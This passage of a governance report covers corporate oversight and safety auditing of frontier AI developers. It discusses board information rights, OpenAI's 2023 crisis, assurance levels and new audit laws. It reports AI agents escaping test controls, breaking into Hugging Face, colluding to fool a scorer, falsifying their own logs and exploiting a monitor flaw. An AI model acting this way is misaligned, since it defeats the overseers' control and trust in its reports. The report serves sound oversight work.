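| Burden of proof in court | On the company, to show an improper purpose | Mostly on the stockholder | Depends on the contract |

Before Delaware introduced the fixed list in March 2025, courts had gradually given stockholders access to emails and texts, some of them many years old, according to Cooley (2025). The list also applies retroactively, except to demands and lawsuits made by 17 February (Mayer Brown, 2025). A court can still order other records if the stockholder has a "compelling need" for them (Goodwin, 2025) and proves by clear and convincing evidence that they are essential.

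The list covers papers that directors received "in connection with actions taken" by the board. If managers sent the board a memo about a failed safety test and the directors took no action, the company could argue that the list doesn't cover the memo. A stockholder would then struggle to get the best evidence that the directors had ignored a warning.

Venture investors usually rely on contracts for information. Standard agreements give large investors annual and quarterly accounts and a yearly budget, but often let the company exclude competitors. This is awkward for AI developers, whose biggest investors are often also rivals. Some investors get to appoint an observer, who attends board meetings but cannot vote. Microsoft had one at OpenAI for several months before giving up the seat in July 2024.

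A board seat can give an investor access to more information than its contract does. Laster wrote that when a director openly represents a stockholder, the stockholder is generally entitled to the same information as the director. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, might use this argument to get the information available to the directors it elects. It would probably have to show that those directors represent the trust, and the company could reply that they are independent.

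### What must a board find out?

Directors of Delaware corporations also have a duty to watch for problems in the company. *In re Caremark* (1996) concerned a health-care company that had paid about $250 million because of illegal payments to doctors. The court wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a reporting system that would alert them to such problems. Under *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), directors breach this duty if they don't try to set up a system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings.

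In 2015, listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no food-safety committee and no rule requiring managers to pass them on to the board. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a stockholder's suit go ahead because food safety was the central risk for a company that made only ice cream.

In 2021, a judge allowed a similar suit against Boeing's directors to proceed, after two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and managers largely chose when to raise the subject. The case settled for $237.5 million.

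By this standard, a frontier developer's board should assign severe risks to a committee, discuss them at fixed intervals and require managers to report serious failures between meetings. If a model escaped its test environment in four out of a hundred runs, managers would have to tell the board. The duty does not require directors to make the right decision, so a board that heard about the escapes, questioned the engineers and approved the release would probably have met it, even if the model later caused damage.

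In January 2023, Laster ruled in a case about McDonald's that officers have a related duty to look for serious problems in their own areas and report them upward.

Claims against directors are hard to win. The *Caremark* opinion called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law", because a stockholder has to show bad faith, not just carelessness. A stockholder also usually needs detailed facts about the board before a court will let the case proceed. Boeing's stockholders obtained more than 630,000 pages of records by inspection before they filed their complaint. The 2025 amendments may make such claims harder to bring, according to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq.

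An AI developer's directors could also cite the SolarWinds case if they were sued for poor oversight. Hackers used the software company's products to reach thousands of customers, and its full board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years. A Delaware court dismissed the stockholders' suit in 2022, partly because the company had not broken any cybersecurity law. California's SB 53 weakens that defense for large AI developers by making it illegal for them to violate their own published safety frameworks. But normally only stockholders can bring these suits, and most stockholders in a private company are investors or employees, who may not want to damage the company's reputation before it goes public.

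### What OpenAI's directors did not know

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at the company, and the outside directors were AI policy researcher Helen Toner, entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Quora's chief executive, Adam D'Angelo. On 17 November, the outside directors and Sutskever dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but he returned within days.

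Toner testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit, that managers routinely left directors uninformed about major developments, including the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, testified that the board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of communication (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so her account calls for more caution. In a 2024 podcast, Toner also said that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund and had given directors inaccurate information about safety procedures.

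Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) describes two incidents from the winter of 2022. In a board meeting, Altman said that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. Nobody mentioned this during a six-hour board meeting, and the outside directors learned of it only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway afterward.

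Mira Murati, then OpenAI's technology chief, described a similar problem among the managers. She testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a model to skip the internal safety board, and that she did not believe him (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). David Schizer, a nonprofit-governance expert called by Musk, said a board could not accept such conduct if it was proven, Piedmont Exedra reports.

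Altman disputes Toner's account. In 2024, he said OpenAI had often discussed its release plans with the board and had regarded ChatGPT as a low-key preview of a model that had been available for months. At the trial, when Musk's lawyer listed former directors' accusations of dishonesty, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was unaware of them. Gold and Delouya (2026) report this in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*.

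In December 2023, OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, it concluded that:

- a breakdown in trust, not a concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances, had led to the dismissal
- the directors' public statement had accurately described their reasons
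- they had acted within their authority, but without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond
- his conduct "did not mandate removal"

OODA Loop (2024) reports that Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, said the review found that the old board had acted in good faith.

OpenAI published only this summary, which does not cover what had destroyed the directors' trust, whether Altman had misled them or whether anyone had skipped a required safety review. The review's finding about product safety is also less reassuring than it sounds, because directors who could not trust what managers told them could not judge whether the next model was safe, even if they had not considered any particular model dangerous. The verdict in Musk's case did not resolve the dispute either.

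Delaware gives a nonprofit's directors inspection rights too, so OpenAI's directors could have demanded many of the missing records. Section 220(d), which grants these rights, does not mention subsidiaries. OpenAI's subsidiaries ran its commercial business, but the nonprofit controlled them and could have ordered them to cooperate.

The right to information helped most when directors already knew of something to check. Toner could check the three GPT-4 approvals because Altman had mentioned them in front of her, but she had no reason to request records of a test in India that she had never heard of. She could not easily have asked for everything, either. In a 2016 case, a judge indicated that directors should request what they need instead of "all communications", according to Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains Director Right To Information*. A director who asks a good question may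 still get a false answer, as Kalisman did, and a court can correct this only after the director discovers it.

### Getting bad news to the board

The simplest remedy is a safety report with fixed contents, which directors would receive every month whether or not they asked. It would list each model that anyone outside the company could use, including in limited trials, along with the release date and the person who approved it. It would also cover serious test failures, skipped reviews and disagreements between safety staff and management.

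If OpenAI's directors had received such reports in late 2022, they would have learned of both ChatGPT's launch and the test in India within about a month. They would then have known more about the company in 2023, when they were deciding how far to trust Altman. A manager could still have left something out, but that would have broken a clear rule, so the directors would not have had to argue about what someone should have mentioned.

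Internal audit would check whether such reports were true. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a team independent of management that reports directly to the board. The team would attend meetings, interview staff and check documents to see whether the company was following its own safety framework.

At OpenAI, an internal auditor who compared GPT-4's trials with the safety board's approvals could have found the unapproved features and the test in India. The directors would then have had an independent record of the problem months before they dismissed Altman. But Schuett writes that it is hard to tell what, if anything, internal audit would have changed.

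He also warns that internal audit can slow a company down, that managers can gain influence over the audit, and that its value depends on the people doing it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) adds that the quality of the work depends on how much technical information the auditors get. The findings of an annual audit may arrive after the company has withdrawn the model.

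Schuett distinguishes the chief risk officer, who tells the board how large the risks are, from the head of internal audit, who tells it how far to trust the officer's reports. The risk officer should meet the outside directors regularly without the chief executive present, and only the board should be able to dismiss the officer.

The events of 2023 suggest that protection from dismissal matters more than access. Sutskever was a director and could have raised his concerns at any meeting, but he spent months gathering evidence about Altman, much of it from Murati, before sending a 52-page memo to the three outside directors. A risk officer whose job was to report such problems might have told the board sooner, but only if the officer trusted the board to keep the source confidential.

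Outside directors also need lawyers and technical experts of their own choosing, paid for by the company. *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) reports that witnesses at Musk's trial blamed Altman's dismissal on bad legal advice to the board, while experts thought poor governance was the more likely cause. WilmerHale later found that the board had not questioned Altman or checked the evidence before the vote. Independent lawyers could have done both, and although the directors might still have dismissed him, they could have explained their decision better.

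Under the *Kalisman* ruling, a committee can keep its lawyers' advice from another director if the board sets up the committee openly. Altman's colleagues would have had to give up some secrecy to do this, because Altman, as a director, would have known that they were investigating something.

Staff also need a way to reach the board. In 2022, directors learned about the test in India only because an employee happened to meet one of them. With a hotline to the outside directors, staff could have reported the test earlier, provided they knew the review was required and felt safe reporting that someone had skipped it. OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline in March 2024.

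Employees who have access to a hotline can still fear losing their jobs. In October 2026, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to its Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies. At least two of the three employees had helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak, and denied leaking information to the press. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement.

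The committee should have been able to hear both sides before the three left, whatever the reason for the dismissals. A board could require its safety committee to review the dismissal of anyone who has recently investigated an incident or reported a safety concern.

### What directors cannot tell the public

Directors generally have to keep the company's information confidential. Morgans Hotel Group feared that Kalisman would pass legal advice to the investment firm he had helped found. Laster answered that the company could sue Kalisman if he misused it. An outside director who learns that a model escaped can vote against releasing it, try to persuade the other directors or resign. Whistleblower laws protect some reports to the authorities, but a director who gave the test logs to a journalist would risk a lawsuit.

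Nolan (2026) observes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Giving directors more information would not by itself change that. If a director of a reporting company resigns over a disagreement about how it operates, the company must generally disclose the disagreement and file any letter the director wrote about it. Anthropic now has this duty, but a private developer can announce a director's replacement without mentioning the disagreement.

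## What would a safety audit examine, and with what access?

An auditor could examine much of the same material an outside director would, and then publish a conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how safety audits could work.

One definition of a frontier AI audit requires an independent auditor with "deep, secure access to non-public information". The auditor verifies the developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards.

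A company that claims little gives an auditor little to verify. For example, an auditor could confirm the claim "we thought about safety before deploying this system" without learning much. The auditor therefore also evaluates the company against its own policies, the law and good industry practice. This is harder, because existing laws mostly require a developer to have safety policies and set few standards for how good those policies must be.

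This kind of audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behavior, the security of models and data, and harm from chatbot use, such as emotional dependence or self-harm. Brundage and colleagues find that the California and New York laws leave out harm from chatbot use. An audit that covered it could examine how OpenAI handles users who talk about suicide, which outsiders have so far learned about mainly from lawsuits.

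### Why examine the whole company?

In July 2026, OpenAI was internally testing how well several of its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards for the tests. The models got around the controls that kept them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, as OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

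An auditor who examined only OpenAI's released products would have had no reason to look at that model. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests models for deceptive behavior and wants deeper access for its own work, but the argument is sound because the research model was not being prepared for release.

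Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an abstraction error. The auditor is right about the thing examined and wrong about the company. It can happen in several ways:

- The public product is well controlled, while an internal model has wider permissions.
- The company loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool after the audit.
- A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat does harm when it can take many actions in a row.
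- The public service is secure, but the model's weights are not, so a thief could run the model without its safeguards.

To avoid these errors, they want auditors to examine a company's models, computing hardware and governance together. Training a large model takes so much computing power that hardware usage records can reveal a model the company didn't mention. Governance records help the auditor decide how far to trust the other evidence, for example by showing whether the person who wrote a test report was under pressure to meet a release date.

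### What an auditor would ask for

Brundage and colleagues list dozens of kinds of access in an appendix. The table groups the main ones and adds an example of what an auditor could learn from each.

| Material | Examples | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Released versions, versions with few safeguards, internal activity, weights | What a model could do if its safeguards failed |
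| Training records | Design, training methods, summaries of training data, saved earlier versions | Whether the company tested the version it uses |
| Computing records | Computing power given to each project, logs of training runs | Whether the company has left out a model |
| Governance records | Board minutes, approval emails, internal warnings, incident reports | Who approved a release and who objected |
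| Staff | Interviews with employees, executives and directors, meetings, casual conversations | Whether people follow the written rules |
| Messages from outsiders | User complaints, reports of security flaws, letters from researchers | Whether the company ignored a warning |

Access to versions of the model with few safeguards is important because an ordinary model refuses dangerous requests. An auditor who sees only refusals can't tell whether the model lacks the ability to help or its safeguards are blocking it, and a clever user may get past those safeguards.

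A safety audit should also include casual conversations, since OpenAI's outside directors learned of the unapproved test of GPT-4 in India from one in a hallway.

Developers worry that access on this scale would expose their secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A leak could also help criminals get past a safeguard.

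Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors work on the company's premises or on laptops that it monitors, under agreements that make them liable for leaks. The company could also divide the most sensitive material among several auditors. Businesses already use similar arrangements in mergers, where a small "clean team" reads the other company's confidential files but stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Auditors need some secrecy too, because a developer that saw their test questions could train its model to pass.

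These precautions make leaks less likely, but they don't determine what the auditor may publish. A person familiar with past reviews told Reuters that some information that developers regard as crucial intellectual property is also relevant to a model's risks. If the auditor leaves this information out of the published report, readers may have to accept a conclusion without seeing the main evidence for it.

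### Four levels of assurance

An audit can last three weeks or several years, so readers need to know which kind they are looking at. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit can give. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Most of what the company says | $300,000–$600,000 |
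| AAL-2: moderate | At least several months | Partial view of models' internal workings, samples of test logs, computing and incident records, interviews across departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3: high | Several years | Full access to all models, and the right to examine any system, process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
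| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | Full access, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, or an obvious conflict between a company's policies and its documents. At AAL-2, auditors can also detect sloppy work, selective reporting of favorable results, and staff who ignore the written rules. Neither level can rule out fraud, but AAL-3 should expose most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs.

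AAL-4 is for readers who assume the company will cheat whenever it can. The idea comes from arms control. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might one day need such audits to check each other's developers.

The January 2026 paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It is less consistent about AAL-3. The summary describes both AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible, but the paper later calls AAL-3 at least "very difficult" and only AAL-4 "infeasible". It suggested that AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

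Fees are a poor reason for a large developer to refuse an AAL-2 audit. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. The greater burden is probably the time senior engineers would have to spend answering the auditors' questions.

### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer says it tested a model before using it internally. The test report is dated 3 March, and managers say staff began using the model on 10 March.

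At AAL-1, the auditor reads the report, interviews the head of testing and gets a signed statement from management. The auditor can also run some tests to check whether the reported results are plausible. If nothing looks wrong, the auditor can say so, but both dates still come from the company.

At AAL-2, the auditor compares the test logs with a sample of computing records. The records might show that a research team started using the model on 24 February, a week before the test report. The claim would then be false, perhaps only because the testers didn't know what the researchers were doing. The auditor would also repeat some of the tests and check that the company had tested the same version that its staff were using. But the auditor could miss early use by a team outside the sample.

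At AAL-3, the auditor can follow each approval as it happens and check the claim for every model. A model missing from the company's list should show up as unexplained use of computing power. Someone who had tampered with the monitoring software could still hide the model.

AAL-4 is meant to stop a company from faking the date it first used a model internally. Hardware would produce signed records of what it had run and when, and separate audit teams would check them. To fake the date, the company would have to get past all of these checks without any employee reporting it.

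Even a verified claim that a developer tested its model could be of little use, because it doesn't show what the tests covered or whether the model passed. In the Hugging Face incident, the danger came from the tests themselves. A developer could truthfully say that it had tested a model before using it internally, even though the model had attacked another company during the test.

An auditor with a fixed checklist would mark this claim as confirmed and move on. Critics warn that audits become this kind of box-ticking, and Brundage and colleagues share the concern. They note that companies tend to aim at whatever an auditor measures, and that traditional standards take years to update while AI can change within months. They would therefore fix the goals of an audit but let auditors choose their own tests and widen the inquiry when they find something unexpected.

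An auditor who is free to decide what to examine could ask whether the test environment was secure. But giving auditors more freedom makes their results harder to compare and makes it easier for a developer to look for a lenient auditor. Flexible audits therefore need someone to check the auditors' work.

### From early pilots to the Hugging Face investigation

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has done much of the outside work so far, but it did not regard its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as auditing. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR worked under confidentiality agreements, had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

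METR's later reviews of Anthropic's risk reports came closer to a safety audit. Brundage and colleagues count its review of a report on sabotage by Anthropic's models among the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that METR carried out several such reviews in the year to October 2026. This format is limited because the company writes the report and selects the evidence, so a reviewer is more likely to notice a weak argument than a missing fact.

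In May 2026, METR published a study of whether AI systems could escape control inside the companies that develop them. One part of it tested Anthropic's defenses as well as its model. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a tester spent three weeks inside the company, pretending to be a malicious Claude and looking for a way to operate without getting caught.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days there over three visits. OpenAI had planned only one visit, but invited them back to address questions and data gaps they had raised. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

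They found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had discovered a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, and they wanted to trick the automated scorer into passing them. The attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

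In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, agents had successfully falsified the record of their own actions. The falsifications were small, but auditors rely heavily on such records. In January, Brundage and colleagues expected it would be at least a few months before AI systems could undermine audits through very sophisticated scheming. The agents in July were trying to fool a scorer, not an auditor, but their methods suggest that developers need tamper-evident logs well before they attempt an AAL-4 audit.

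OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training and a later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators did not examine OpenAI's internal investigation or its planned fixes. They had about 1,300 transcripts, far more than they could read in the time available, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

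More time and data helped. On their third visit, the investigators learned that a word they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues said that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They acknowledged that they did not want to discourage other developers from inviting investigators and that this influenced some drafting and editing decisions, but they stood by their findings.

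The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's proposals for a more thorough investigation than the six-day review. Investigators would run the models themselves to reproduce the behavior, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. That search might show whether OpenAI had missed earlier warnings, which was outside the review's scope.

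An investigation of one incident also can't show how common such incidents are. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The court has not yet tested that allegation. An auditor of the whole company would ask for a full list of incidents and compare it with the system logs.

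### How quickly does an audit go out of date?

In a separate pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors the company's agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and its devices never left the building, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

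The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this.

The summary came out on 22 October and described the system as it was on or before 21 July. OpenAI expanded the system during the review, so the findings were at least partly out of date by publication. OpenAI could still use them to fix flaws it had missed, but a customer could not use the summary to judge whether the system was safe in October.

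Brundage and colleagues would check each part of a company's operations according to how quickly it changes. An auditor might examine governance once or twice a year, review each major training run, release or incident when it happens, and use software to monitor settings that change daily. Each conclusion would name the model version and safeguards it covered, and would lapse if either changed materially. This would stop a company from advertising an outdated result, but experts have not agreed on how large a change should count. If every small update canceled the result, a company that updates its models constantly would rarely have a valid audit.

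### What the September pledges produced

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would bring in embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on AI alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

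METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR can say publicly if it disagrees with a removal. These are much better terms than METR and Redwood had in their summer pilot at OpenAI, where they could not independently disclose what the company had removed.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs permission to publish. Anthropic's partnership with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is at an early stage.

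OpenAI named four groups on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a specific task:

- Apollo Research will check whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.
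- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests of alignment that OpenAI runs after the main stage of training.

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least be able to learn what it was not allowed to see.

This is less than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the program as much more restrictive than "employee level" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive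 conversation. An employee who knew about a skipped safety review might therefore say nothing.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups and their planned work but concludes that the program does not meet Altman's commitment.

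By the assurance levels, Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to AAL-2 than AAL-3, because full access would include the design of the models. OpenAI's assessors may learn a great deal about their separate subjects, but four favorable reports would not amount to a favorable report on the company, because a serious problem could lie in an area that none of them examined.

Anthropic and OpenAI both announced the access before any results were published. METR was due to publish its assessments of Anthropic later, and OpenAI said that reports from its four groups would follow. Anthropic compared its arrangement to the supervision of large banks, where regulators station permanent examiners. Unlike banks, which must admit the examiners their regulators send, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

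## Who may audit a developer, and who checks the auditors?

An auditor who depends on a company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient this year. Working for free removes only part of the problem: the unpaid Hugging Face investigators still did not want to discourage other developers from inviting them. A small nonprofit that studies frontier models may worry more about losing access than losing a fee.

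### An experiment with factory auditors

The best evidence on this conflict comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Polluting plants there had to commission yearly environmental audits from state-certified firms, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement.

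The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly picked 233 for the new system and randomly assigned an auditor to each. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee high enough to cover real measurements. Engineers repeated a random fifth of the readings to check them. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

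Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the dust and soot in smoke, but independent measurements put the figure at 59%. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so the main problem was not a lack of skill.

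The plants with honest auditors also polluted less. Their emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, because the state could penalize or close plants with very high readings. The researchers simultaneously changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most.

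### What would work for AI?

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Developers would pay a public agency, and the agency would pay the auditor a fixed fee. Illinois already plans to charge large developers for the cost of running its AI safety law, so it could collect audit fees the same way.

Random assignment would be harder for frontier AI than it was in Gujarat, where many firms could measure smoke from a chimney. Only a few organizations can test a frontier model, and they have different specialties. A regulator could instead choose the auditor from the qualified candidates and stop the developer from replacing it without a good reason.

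A second team could check some of an auditor's findings by rerunning a sample of the tests on a saved copy of the same model, or by recounting the hours of computing in a usage log. But nobody can remeasure a conclusion such as "safety staff feel free to object to a release", and two honest auditors might disagree about it. If auditors earned bonuses for accuracy, they might concentrate on claims that a second team could easily check.

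Gujarat also had a legal limit for each pollutant, whereas AI auditors mostly have to compare a developer with its own policies. An honest auditor could therefore report that a company had followed a weak safety framework. Better incentives for auditors would make that report more reliable without making the model safer.

### What the audit rules require

Illinois is the only one of the three states with frontier AI safety laws to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its law, SB 315, covers the same large developers as California's SB 53. The House passed it 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

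Two further California laws, signed on 9 September 2026, regulate auditors but do not require any developer to hire one. The EU's code of practice requires outside tests of models rather than an audit of the company. The details below come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and the EU code.

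| | Illinois: SB 315 | California: SB 813 | California: AB 1405 | EU: code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer hire someone? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No | Yes, to test models with systemic risk, with exceptions |
| Who qualifies | Anyone with demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting model-safety specialists | Organizations that the state designates, under criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Auditors on a state registry, compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Evaluators with relevant expertise and adequate information security |
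| What they examine | Compliance with the act's main section, including the developer's own framework | The risks of an AI system or model, using methods the organization proposes | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | The model's dangerous abilities and behavior |
| Who receives the report | The developer; a redacted copy goes to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency | Not specified | The developer | The developer, which includes it in its report to the AI Office |
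| What the public sees | A summary and the redacted report, within 30 days | The state's criteria for auditors | The auditor's registration details | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk |

### Illinois: a compulsory audit by a chosen auditor

SB 315 prohibits the most obvious conflicts of interest. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the results. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor and can replace it the next year, as the plants in Gujarat did. The act does not limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor or prevent the auditor's staff from taking jobs with the developer afterward.

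The act also doesn't define a financial interest. Accenture, for example, owns Faculty, one of Anthropic's outside evaluators, and announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude. It is unclear whether a court would regard that as a financial interest. Donations raise a similar question, because an evaluator could take no money from a developer and still depend on one of its shareholders. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round, also finances AI safety nonprofits.

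Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants wrote the standards of that name for financial accounts, and AI safety has no equivalent. The act is more specific about the report, which must describe:

- whether the developer has substantially complied, and any material deviations
- its internal controls, including how much authority the responsible senior staff have
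- the auditor's methods, the information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest

The required audit covers only the act's section on frameworks and risk reports. The duty to report incidents to the state is in another section, so an auditor would have to check whether the developer followed its own incident response procedures, but not necessarily whether it reported each incident to the state on time.

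The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying or keep the material on its premises. It then redacts the finished report under rules like those in SB 53.

State officials also get the redacted version. If they ask for the full report, the developer may still make the permitted redactions. This is a serious weakness, because officials can't easily tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing finding. Another clause exempts unredacted copies from public-records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some, but the act does not specify how.

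Legislators clarified who could be an auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect company secrets in response to concerns from Anthropic and others, according to My Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. They also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028. The act sets a deadline for publishing an audit but not for finishing it. A developer could follow a federal standard instead only if that standard required equivalent audits.

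### California: rules for auditors without a duty to hire one

SB 813 creates a kind of quality mark for auditors. California's Government Operations Agency will designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), which must show that they have technical experts and can manage conflicts of interest. The agency can suspend or remove an IVO for misrepresentation, poor records or weak cybersecurity. The company being assessed may pay the IVO at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

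Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and changes in its funding. The report need not include the IVO's findings about any developer. An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to set minimum and advanced standards for AI systems, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The final law instead has the agency identify standards with help from working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

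AB 1405 is stricter but narrower. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry or refer the case to the attorney general. SB 813, its companion law, defines a covered audit as one that checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. METR's current work at Anthropic probably falls outside that definition, because METR is assessing risks rather than compliance with a California statute.

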